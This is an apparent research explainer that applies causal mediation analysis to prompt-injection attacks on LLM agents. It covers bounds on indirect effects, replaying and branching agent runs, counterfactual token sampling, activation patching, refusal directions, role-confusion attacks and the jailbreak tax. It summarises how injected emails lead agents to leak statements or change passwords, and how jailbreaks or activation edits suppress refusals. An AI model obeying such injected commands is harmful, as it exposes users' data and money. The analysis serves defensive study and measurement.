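The first and last rows are the bounds under randomisation alone. If we also assume that complying never prevents harm, q cannot exceed 60%, and the indirect effect lies between 0 and 24 points.

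Varying q in this way is a simple sensitivity analysis, which shows how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. The original estimate of 22 points uses a q of 5%, the harm rate in the runs where the assistant resisted. Compliance would account for less than half of the 25 points only if q exceeded 28.75%, almost six times that rate. Someone who knows the inboxes may be able to rule out a q that high. Imai and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis essential even in randomised experiments, and they developed a method for linear models. Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis designed for cross-world confounding of the kind in the knee example, so bounds are more useful there.

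Bounds can also be informative when the model sometimes acts unprompted. In the GPT-5 results from *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, for example, the assistant often recommended the attacker's target even with neutral text. If the user can authorise only what the assistant recommends, the hybrid is the share of cases in which the assistant would have recommended the target anyway and the user authorises it under attack. The first condition holds in 43.1% of cases and the second in 88.2%, so both hold in between 31.3% and 43.1% of cases.

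The user authorised the target in 11.8% of cases with neutral text. Subtracting that rate leaves a direct effect of 19.5 to 31.3 points, and the rest of the total effect, 45.1 to 56.9 points, is indirect. Ignoring sampling error, 59% to 74% of the attack's effect therefore came from making the assistant recommend the target more often. This calculation assumes that cases in the two conditions are comparable, but it does not need the cross-world assumption, and it allows confounding between recommendation and authorisation.

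## How can one generate the output the model would have produced?

An experimenter can get much closer to rerunning the past with a language model than with a hospital patient. When a patient dies, nobody can go back and try another treatment on the same patient, and *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses this case to introduce counterfactuals. A language model's weights stay the same between runs, it has no memory beyond the text in its context, and software can restore a test inbox to its earlier state. Runs can still differ by chance, because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, and the environment may have some randomness of its own.

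### Replaying a run up to the injection

The simplest method is to return to the moment before the model responds and let it respond again. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* does this with recorded AgentDojo runs. The researchers repeat a run's tool calls up to the step where the agent first reads the injection, and check that the rebuilt prompt matches the original byte for byte. They then let the agent continue to the end several times with fresh random draws. They analysed 18,091 of these continuations, which they call branches, usually eight per starting state for agents without written reasoning and four for agents with it. This method also works for models available only through an API.

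An exact match matters because small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When the researchers moved the tool descriptions from the start of the prompt to after the newest message, Qwen3-8B's compliance in the banking tasks fell from 48% to 29%.

In the banking tasks, the model attempted the attacker's goal in 48% of runs and fully achieved it in 34%, according to AgentDojo's own check. In the Slack tasks, the rates were 68% and 60%. So about 71% of the complying runs in banking and 88% in Slack achieved the attacker's whole goal, and some of the others still sent the attacker money.

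Branches also show how much of the outcome depends on the situation and how much on what the agent does after reading the injection. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent complies from state s, and ȳ the overall compliance rate. The law of total variance gives

$$\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) = \text{Var}_s[p(s)] + \mathbb{E}_s[p(s)(1-p(s))]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between states, and the second is the variance between branches of the same state. The paper reports V, the first term's share of the total variance. Suppose an assistant complies in 40% of runs. V is 1 if it always complies in 40% of inboxes and never in the others, and 0 if it complies 40% of the time in every inbox. If it complies 60% of the time in accountants' inboxes and 20% of the time in an equal number of others, V is 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17.

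| Agent and tasks | Compliance, no reasoning | Compliance, reasoning | V, no reasoning | V, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 60% | 38% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Slack | 78% | 67% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, workspace | 8% | 6% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 49% | 44% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, all four | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
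| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The banking rate of 60% is higher than the 48% above, probably because all the branches start after the agent has read the injection.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's response is nearly settled once it reads the injection (V = 0.91). With reasoning, V falls to 0.62, and the 95% interval for the drop is 0.22 to 0.38. V falls by a similar amount under AgentDojo's stricter label, from 0.89 to 0.57. The pooled figure of 0.62 is a little misleading because the four sets of tasks have very different compliance rates, so pooling them adds variance between states. In three of the four sets, less than half of the variance was settled at reading. Among the other models, V without reasoning is not always high.

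In mediation analysis, comparing complying and resisting branches of the same state removes every confounder that existed before the injection, but the state must have both kinds of branch. For Qwen3-8B, only 7% of states did without reasoning, and 28% did with reasoning. The other states had only one kind among the few branches available, so positivity appeared to fail there.

The researchers also cut the agent's reasoning short at several points and had it continue four times from each cut, which produced 4,872 continuations. In the banking states whose branches had different outcomes, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variance that remained after the agent had read its input, the first half for 55%, and the first 70% for 62%. Since the continuations share the same state and differ only in the text already written, this is good evidence that the reasoning helps to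 cause compliance and doesn't only describe a decision already made.

Adjusting for the reasoning would still be hard. In one run, the first half of the reasoning never mentioned a password, yet the model changed the user's password as the attacker wanted, both in that run and in all four continuations. Whether the model noticed the attack is also a poor summary of its reasoning, because it discussed the injection early on in most of the runs where it complied and nearly half of those where it resisted.

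The paper resampled only attacked runs. To measure the effect of the instruction, an experimenter would branch from just before the agent reads the email, with the malicious text in some branches and neutral text in the others. Each kind would need more than one branch because, with reasoning enabled, two runs from the same state got the same label in only 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and tasks. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's compliance by 4.6 points, but a comparison with one run per task would show an increase 14% of the time.

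### Executing a recorded output

An experimenter can also take an output the model produced under one condition and execute it under another. To measure Y(x, t), the harm with email x and output t, the experimenter resets the test environment and puts email x in the inbox. The software then carries out the recorded tool calls and delivers the recorded text without calling the model. The experimenter can therefore observe Y(0, t) directly, even if the model would never have produced t after a neutral email.

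Output substitution could provide p₀₁, the harm rate if the assistant attempted the transfer with no malicious email present, which was missing from the invented inbox example. The experimenter can take the 40 complying outputs from the attacked runs and execute them in the same inboxes, with a neutral email in place of the malicious one. If about 57% end in harm, the attempt causes the harm more or less by itself. If only 2% do, the harm also depends on something else in the malicious email.

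In many environments the email would make no difference once the output is fixed. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, treat the environment's response as a function of the agent's action A and random noise:

$$Z = f(A, U_Z)$$

A mail server fits this model because it handles a call the same way whatever led to it. Y(1, t) and Y(0, t) are then equal, so substitution will show no difference. Substitution is informative when the email can also affect the result by another route, for example because the user reads it.

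One can also make the reverse substitution by executing outputs from neutral runs with the malicious email in the inbox. This measures the average of Y(1, T(0)), where T(0) is the output after a neutral email, and so gives the harm that the malicious email does without changing the assistant's output. The reverse substitution doesn't isolate compliance, because T(0) also lacks any refusals that the attack would have provoked.

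Long runs are harder to substitute. The later calls in a recording respond to what earlier calls returned, so they may make no sense if the environment now returns something else. The experimenter could execute only the first recorded call and let the model take over, but the model would then continue from a history it might never have produced. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* has this limitation, since most of its agents start from states that Qwen3-8B reached without reasoning. But it found that making an agent continue from its own partial reasoning did not significantly change the compliance rate.

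An action early in a long run can also cause harm through what the assistant does later. If a filter blocks the first message, the assistant may try another route. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides an action's effect into the part that passes through the later actions of all the agents and the part that passes through the state of the environment.

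Human users can't be reset either. An experimenter can randomly assign people to see one of two recorded outputs and compare the groups' average responses, but can't learn what a particular person would have done had they seen the other output.

### Keeping the random draws fixed

Suppose the assistant forwarded the statement after reading an email that combined a command with a false fraud warning. Would it have forwarded the statement in this run without the warning? Replaying the command alone with new random draws shows how often the assistant complies, but not what it would have done with the draws from this run.

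To answer the question for one run, researchers separate the model's calculations from its random choices. The model gives each possible next token v a score ℓ_v, known as a logit. The sampler adds random noise and picks the token with the highest sum:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + U_v)$$

Each U_v is a sample from the Gumbel distribution, which one can generate by computing −ln(−ln u) for a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, sampling selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Once the noise is fixed, the prompt determines the whole output.

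Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at every token, change part of the text, and regenerate the rest with the same noise. In one example, a model's output gives its favourite colour as blue, the colour of the sea. Changing blue to purple and regenerating the rest with fresh noise produces a thank-you to the user for asking. Using the original noise instead produces the explanation that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer.

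The match is often only partial. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure and loses everyone she loves. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve and kept the sampling noise the same, the new story began identically but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter the probabilities enough to change a token, and every later token is then conditioned on different text.

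Often nobody has saved the noise. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw noise consistent with a text the model has already produced. As an invented example, suppose the assistant's first word determines what it does. The probabilities of "Forward", "Summarise" and "Refuse" are 40%, 40% and 20% after the full attack, and 20%, 50% and 30% after the command alone. The assistant received the full attack and wrote "Forward".

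We use the logarithms of the probabilities as scores and first draw the sum for "Forward", which is the highest, from the standard Gumbel distribution. Suppose it is 0.50. We then draw sums for the other two words from Gumbel distributions shifted by their scores, keeping only values below 0.50. Subtracting each word's score from its sum gives its noise, which we add to the word's score for the command alone.

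| First word | Score, full attack | Sum drawn | Noise | Score, command alone | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −0.92 | 0.50 | 1.42 | −1.61 | −0.19 |
| Summarise | −0.92 | 0.10 | 1.02 | −0.69 | 0.32 |
| Refuse | −1.61 | −1.00 | 0.61 | −1.20 | −0.59 |

"Summarise" now has the highest sum, so with this noise the assistant would have ignored the command. Other noise would also have produced "Forward" after the full attack, so we repeat the procedure many times. The assistant still forwards the statement in 50% of the repetitions, summarises in 29% and refuses in 21%. For a longer text, we would do the same at every token.

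*Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to rewrite student work so that it deserves a different score but still resembles the original. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then examined how sentences mentioning the Louvre and Paris would have read if the edited model had written them. Only 54.6% of the new versions put the museum in Rome, and other details often changed. In principle, the same method could show how a harmful output would have read after a different round of safety training.

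Chatzi and colleagues combined fixed noise with a form of output substitution. They had Llama 3 8B invent records of people, changed a person's sex, and regenerated the income while keeping the recorded occupation and other attributes that preceded income. This measures a direct effect of sex on income. To measure the total effect, they also let the attributes between sex and income change. In both cases, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their recorded sex was changed to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when theirs was changed to male. This pattern was not visible in the original records because men and women had equal median incomes.

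For an agent, the outcome also depends on randomness in the environment. Farzaneh and colleagues studied an agent that configures a mobile network, where traffic and signal strength vary by chance. They used a simulator to infer the conditions behind each observed run, then simulated the same conditions with a different request. In their tests, a more detailed simulator stood in for the real network, and they defined the true answer as the result of rerunning it with the same random seed. For data throughput, the method's average error was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the detailed simulator and 0.33 for a fresh run on the simpler one. These errors therefore measure how well the method recovers an answer that depends on how the detailed simulator generates randomness.

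### Different samplers, different counterfactuals

A sampler need not use Gumbel noise. It could lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw one random number, and pick the token on whose segment the number falls. This also gives every token the right probability, but the counterfactuals depend on the order of the tokens. If the assistant wrote "Forward" after the full attack, the chances of each first word with the command alone are as follows:

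| How the sampler works | Forward | Summarise | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| One number, in the order Forward, Summarise, Refuse | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One number, in the order Forward, Refuse, Summarise | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| A fresh draw for the new prompt | 20% | 50% | 30% |

In all four rows, the assistant forwards the statement in 40% of all runs after the full attack and in 20% with the command alone, so we could not identify the right row however many experiments we ran on the outputs. If refusals tend to leak account details, the choice of row also changes the estimate of how much harm this run would have caused without the warning.

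Averages do not have this problem. Removing the false warning lowers compliance by 20 points in every row, and fresh runs are enough to measure that drop. They are also enough to measure the average harm from executing one condition's outputs in another, as long as the environment's randomness is independent of the model's.

Oberst and Sontag proposed Gumbel noise because some samplers give counterfactuals that seem unreasonable. In their example, the second of four outcomes occurs, and a change leaves its probability at 25% while lowering the third outcome's from 30% to 25%. A sampler that takes the outcomes in their numbered order implies that the third would have occurred instead. They rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can switch to another only if the change raises the other's probability relative to that of the outcome that occurred.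 For instance, if there are only two possible tokens and one with a 60% chance is sampled, it must be sampled again when its chance rises to 70%.

Gumbel noise meets this condition, but Ravfogel and colleagues note that other kinds of noise do too. Gumbel noise is the only choice if one assumes that the sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picks the highest sum. They justify this assumption mainly by its long use in research on human choice. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) reaches a unique answer by assuming instead that the possible outcomes have an order and that a higher noise value never leads to an outcome lower in that order. Applying this assumption to tokens would require someone to choose their order.

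*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that rerunning the model on the changed prompt already gives the right counterfactual, as in the last row of the table. On this view, the model picks tokens at random, and the token it picked after one prompt carries no information about what it would have picked after another. Gumbel noise adds a preference for outputs close to the original. This helps someone who wants a minimally edited text, but not someone looking for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different output. Fixed noise also requires access to the sampler, which most commercial models do not allow.

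Fresh draws seem the better default for judging compliance, because the result then does not depend on software details unrelated to the model's training or the attack. They also make the cross-world assumption hold automatically among runs from the same state, since compliance after a neutral email is then independent of everything that follows the malicious one. This follows from how we define the counterfactual and provides no evidence about the model. Someone who needs an answer about one particular leak could report a range instead. In the example, the chance that the assistant would have forwarded the statement without the false warning is between 0% and 50% for any sampler.

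The range shrinks when the state determines the outcome. If replays show that the assistant never complies with the command alone in this inbox, it would not have complied in this run under any sampler. For an agent with a V near 1, replays are therefore enough to answer most questions about individual runs. The choice of sampler matters most for agents that reason before they act, if their V falls as Qwen3-8B's did.

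### Counterfactuals about meaning

Fixed noise has another drawback when the same token can mean different things. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. We then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion and option 2 were to face the animal. The token "2" was sampled the first time, so its inferred noise is likely to be high. Reusing that noise makes the agent more likely to choose "2" and face the lion, although its first choice suggests caution.

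Their remedy is to infer noise for the meaning of an action instead of its tokens. If the meaning that matters is compliance, M, the method has three steps:

1. Record whether the assistant complied, and infer the noise in M that is consistent with this.
2. Apply that noise to the changed prompt to find out whether the assistant would have complied.
3. Sample outputs from the changed prompt, giving more weight to those that match the answer from step 2.

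This needs only samples from the model, although it may need many. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging the counterfactuals over all possible noise gives the model's ordinary output probabilities for the new prompt.

They tested the method on short biographies, after altering GPT2-XL so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with the method and in 40% with token-level noise. In a test with emotions in Reddit comments, the rates were 2% and 32%. The low rates are less impressive because the method conditions on the profession or emotion, the same attribute used to measure change. When another language model chose the categories for the comments, the rates rose to 27% and 54%.

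For the inbox assistant, the method avoids mistaking a repeated word for repeated compliance, but the analyst still has to choose how noise affects M. Suppose the assistant complies with the full attack in 40% of runs and with the command alone in 20%. If the analyst assumes that every run that complies with the command alone would also comply with the full attack, then half of the runs that complied with the full attack would have complied without the false warning. If the analyst instead assumes that the noise in M is independent for the two emails, only a fifth would have.

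## Can compliance be located inside the model?

An experimenter can't make a model comply without choosing a complying output for it. But if some internal state determined whether the model would comply before the model wrote anything, the experimenter could set that state and let the model write the output. Compliance would then be a mediator that comes before the output, rather than a feature of it.

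### Copying a state from one run into another

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, and the layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and measure how the output changes. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis to find which neurons and attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry gender bias. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis.

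In activation patching, the prompt is the treatment, the copied activation is the mediator, and the output is the outcome. Unlike studies of people, patching makes the hybrid Y(1, M(0)) observable. The experimenter saves the activation from the neutral run, pastes it into the attacked run and records the output, without needing a cross-world assumption.

In an invented example, the inbox assistant has a 40% chance of starting to forward the bank statement after reading the malicious email and a 0% chance after reading a neutral one. Copying an activation from the neutral run into the run with the malicious email lowers the 40% to 10%. Copying the activation from the malicious-email run into the neutral run raises the 0% only to 5%, perhaps because the neutral email contains no address to forward the statement to. The activation therefore accounts for 30 of the 40 points by the first test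 but only 5 by the second.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two tests estimate different quantities, which match the two versions of the natural indirect effect. One version adds the instruction first, and the other changes the mediator first. The 25-point gap is the interaction between the activation and everything that reaches the output by another route. Another route always exists because the residual stream carries information around every component.

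They ranked attention heads by both measures. In GPT-2 small, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With less similar prompts the correlation fell to about 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15 when the task was to predict which name comes next. A malicious email usually differs from a neutral one by much more than one word, so a study of compliance should report both measures. Patching one component at a time can also miss backups, such as heads in GPT-2 small that seem unimportant until researchers disable the heads they replace.

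### Refusal and judged harmfulness

The best-known attempt to find something like compliance inside a model is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one direction, meaning one particular pattern of change in the activations. Removing this pattern made the models refuse less, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests. The researchers scored refusals and harmful content separately, as an analysis of M and Y would require, although the harmful-content score still rated only text.

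In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or that exceed the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues say they use such edits to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish causal mediation.

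A model's judgment that a request is harmful also seems to be separate from its refusal. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening a "harmfulness" direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". So a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. Some jailbreaks also appear to suppress the refusal while leaving the judgment of harmfulness in place. This judgment is not a measure of harm, Y, because it is about the request and the model makes it before there is any output that could do damage.

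Refusal is also only one way of not complying. An assistant that ignores the malicious email and summarises the inbox hasn't refused anything. Nawal and colleagues found that the connection between refusing in words and refusing to act varies between models.

### Moving towards the harmless prompt

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, look for the source of harmful text itself. They use pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They run six small Qwen and Llama models on the harmful prompt, replace part of the model's activations with those from the harmless prompt, and compare the predictions for the next token:

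$$\text{IE} = |P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}| - |P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}}|$$

Each pair of bars means the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens, which can be at most 2. A positive indirect effect (IE) means the patch moved the model's prediction towards its prediction for the harmless prompt.

The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. In the late layers it came mostly from the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which process each token's representation separately, and hardly at all from the attention blocks. The effect for these late MLP blocks was about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation arises mainly in the late MLP blocks.

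But the model answers the harmless prompt, so a patch that moves its prediction towards the one for that prompt may just make it more likely to answer. Suppose the model begins with a refusal 90% of the time on the harmful prompt, a request about bombs, and never on the harmless one. If a patch lowers the 90% to 40%, the distance between the predictions falls from 1.8 to 0.8, and the indirect effect is 1.0. By the paper's reading, the patched component contributes to harmful behaviour, even though the patch makes the model six times as likely to start answering the harmful prompt.

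Whether this is dangerous depends on what the patch carried over, and the score could be 1.0 either way. If the patch carried the topic, the model will start to write about books. If it carried only the judgment that the request is acceptable, the model may start to explain how to make a bomb.

The paper's example does not show which of these happened. For the bomb and book prompts, patching layer 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave an effect of 0.26 and changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". Neither word is a recognisable refusal or the start of a dangerous answer, though Ganguli and Moraffah interpret such changes as the model bypassing its safety guardrails.

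The whole-layer results also don't fit the method the paper describes, which is to replace all the hidden states at a layer. Everything after that layer would then depend only on the harmless prompt, so every layer should get the highest possible score. Since the middle layers scored near zero, the actual procedure must have replaced less, and it is unclear what was replaced. The MLP results don't have this problem, because replacing the output of one MLP block leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

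There is fair evidence that late MLP blocks help determine the next token when the prompts differ in both topic and harmfulness. To separate the effect of topic from that of harmfulness, one could add prompt pairs that differ only in topic, such as tutorials on making a book and making a cake. One could also let the patched model finish its answer and check whether it complies with the harmful request.

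### Signals that can be read but not used

To resist a prompt injection, a model needs to tell the user's instructions apart from commands that merely appear in the data. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether this distinction can be read from a model's activations, and whether changing its representation there changes what the model does.

The researchers wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command was either an instruction to carry out or data in a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, to tell the two apart. In the strictest test, they reversed the association between role and quotation marks after training, so that a probe relying on punctuation would fail. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance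 that the probe ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508, about the same as guessing.

For the second question, they used 100 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They split the activation just before the model's answer into the part along the role direction (the average difference between instructions and data) and the rest. They then copied one part at a time from the weather run into the calculator run and counted how often Qwen chose the weather tool instead.

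| Layer | Role part copied | Everything else copied | Whole activation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% | 100% |

The probe could already decode the role at layers where copying the role part changed no tool choices. A probe's accuracy therefore does not reliably show where a decision can be changed.

The high numbers in the lower rows are harder to interpret. Both requests in a pair are genuine instructions from the user, so the two runs differ in which tool they need, not in the role of the text. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the test shows that tool choice is sensitive to changes along this direction. It doesn't show that turning data into an instruction makes the model obey it.

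Tests on actual attacks suggest that compliance is not located in the role direction. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, attacks on Qwen succeeded 34.6% of the time, and editing the role direction barely changed this rate. Yu and colleagues then computed a second direction from the difference between runs in which the attack had succeeded and runs in which the model had resisted. Editing the second direction lowered the rate to 21.2%. For Llama, editing the role direction lowered the rate from 32.5% to 31.6%, while editing the second direction lowered it to 19.5%. The second direction is closer to compliance because it was computed from whether attacks succeeded, but it could include anything that tends to differ between the two groups of runs, such as how clearly the attacker wrote.

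These edits also transferred poorly between channels, the sources of injected text. Editing with a direction learned from simple tool outputs cut attack success there from 85.2% to 15.4%, but hardly affected attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. Editing with a direction learned from memory attacks cut their success from 62.4% to 18.5% and had little effect in other channels. If a single internal mechanism controlled compliance and these edits had targeted it, each should have worked in every channel. Models may comply by several routes, or each edit may have changed something that accompanies compliance in only one channel.

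Larger models also carry readable signals that do not control their behaviour. For *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the model obeyed it. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes had an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts not seen in training. When they rewrote injections until they fooled Qwen3-8B, the probe detected those injections with an AUROC of 0.999. In the causal diagram, this signal is almost a copy of the treatment, X. It could help determine compliance, but a model can evidently have it and still comply.

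### Does a forged role cause compliance?

Special tags in a chat model's input mark whether each piece of text comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that injections succeed because models infer the author mainly from how text sounds. They trained probes on identical web text inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When they put typical user messages inside tool tags, the probes still assigned a 76% to 88% probability that the text was the user's.

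They then gave an agent one fixed command to leak a file, introduced in 212 different ways, some of which falsely attributed it to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% when it scored it as most like user text. In a separate experiment, attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% after the researchers changed their style and kept the same argument.

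These results show that forged cues change both perceived role and compliance. They fit two different diagrams:

```
Role carries the effect:
   cue ---> perceived role ---> compliance

Role accompanies the effect:
   cue ---> perceived role
    |
    +-----> compliance
```

Mogford, in *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, reproduced the main findings on one of the same models, gpt-oss-20b, and tried to tell the diagrams apart using 16 harmful questions. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction for reasoning-like text changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, which is consistent with the second diagram. But pushing them along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refused ones also barely changed behaviour, so the method was probably too weak to detect an effect.

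Mogford then copied activations from the reworded attacks into runs of the original attacks. Attack success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much, so the experiment left the question open. However, about 95% of the difference between the two versions' activations lay outside the probe's role directions, which is some evidence against the first diagram.

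In a reply to Mogford, one of the paper's authors compared the fixed-command experiment to instrumental variables, a method economists use when they cannot control a cause directly. The introductions vary the perceived role while the command stays the same, so a link between perceived role and success should be causal. Like the complier average effect, this argument requires that the introduction affect compliance only through perceived role. The author thinks any other plausible route would be part of role perception. But an introduction could also make a command more prominent or more like an attack from the model's training.

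A later steering test on gpt-oss-20b gave a more positive result. The experimenters placed the same commands after a plain-text label for either the user or a tool, then subtracted the average activations on the tool-labelled commands from those on the user-labelled ones. Adding this difference to the activations on tool-labelled commands raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from the activations on user-labelled commands lowered success to almost zero. Random changes to the activations had less effect.

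This test is good evidence that something the label changes inside the model can cause compliance, because the text stayed the same while the activations changed. It's weaker evidence about how much of the label's ordinary effect passes through that state. Measuring a natural indirect effect would mean giving the state its ordinary value under the other label, but this test increased the strength of the change until attacks succeeded. The difference between the labels may also include more than role. Both this result and Mogford's could be right, because this test concerned text that seems to come from the user, while Mogford's concerned text that seems to be the model's own reasoning.

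### Unnatural states

All these edits can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods moved activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, because the difference doesn't affect later layers. But in a small network they built, adding the average difference between two classes changed the network's answer as expected, and for one input it did so only by activating a unit that no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answer would have thought the edit revealed the network's normal mechanism.

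One of Yu and colleagues' edits moved activations far from their normal values. It measured how much an activation exceeded its average on benign prompts along the role direction, and subtracted 32 times that amount. An activation one unit above the average therefore ended up 31 units below it. In a controlled test, this lowered attack success from 46% to 26% without reducing accuracy on benign tasks, so the edit may be useful as a defence. But the result is only weak evidence of what the model would do if it correctly recognised the text as data.

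In mediation analysis, this is a failure of consistency. Copying a complete activation from a real run is less artificial, but it carries over everything else that differed between the runs. In another test, Yu and colleagues copied activations from AgentDojo runs where the attack succeeded into matched runs where the model resisted. Attacks then succeeded in 65.4% of those runs, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% for control edits. The copied activation clearly contained something that leads to compliance, but it could also have contained the attacker's address or a plan for using the tool.

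If researchers found a more specific edit that kept the model in a natural state, they could use it to measure the inbox assistant's indirect effect. They would apply it to attacked runs instead of gating the tool call, so the assistant would never see an error message that might change its behaviour. But they would still have to let each run finish and check who received the statement. Two runs can have identical activations and send identical messages, yet only one may cause a loss, because in the other the mail server rejects the message or the customer has already closed the account. Patching can therefore help trace how an instruction leads to compliance, but the damage the output does depends on things outside the model.

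## Once the model complies, how much harm does the output do?

A jailbroken model can comply without causing harm, either because its answer is wrong or because the person fails to make any use of a correct one. Researchers have studied the first possibility by grading the answers of jailbroken models, and the second by giving people access to models and counting how many complete a difficult task.

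### The jailbreak tax

Jailbroken answers are hard to grade because few people know whether a set of bomb instructions would work, and even an expert can't say whether the model would have written better ones if it had never learned to refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and some competition maths. For the Llama models, they either added an instruction not to answer questions on the topic or trained the model on examples of refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve topics it already refused to discuss, such as bombs and drug trafficking. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of a model that had no reason to refuse.

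The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the jailbreak removes:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{P(\text{original model correct}) - P(\text{jailbroken model correct}\mid\text{it answers})}{P(\text{original model correct})}$$

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. The attack that reduced accuracy most on these problems was PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt until the first one answers. It removed 91% of the original accuracy, leaving about 8%. The largest loss in any of the tests was 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only a little. An attack's success rate was not clearly related to how much accuracy it removed, so two attacks with similar success rates may differ greatly in how often their answers are right.

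In one of the reworded problems, the task is to find how much more one drug smuggler earns than another after 20 shipments, and the correct answer is 20 kilograms. The model solved a harmless version of the problem but refused this one. After a jailbreak, it worked through the smuggling version in detail and answered 7. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

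The attacks themselves cause most of the loss in accuracy. Jailbreaks that simply cancelled the instruction to refuse, or retrained the model to answer, restored nearly all of the original accuracy. If we treat the jailbreak's wording as the cause and keep the request the same, the wording makes the model more likely to comply but makes a complying answer less useful.

The tax measures only the second of these. It is close to a controlled direct effect with compliance held at 1, expressed as a fraction of the original accuracy. This effect is normally hard to measure, because when a model refuses the plain request, we can't see how well it would have answered. These tests use the original model's answers instead.

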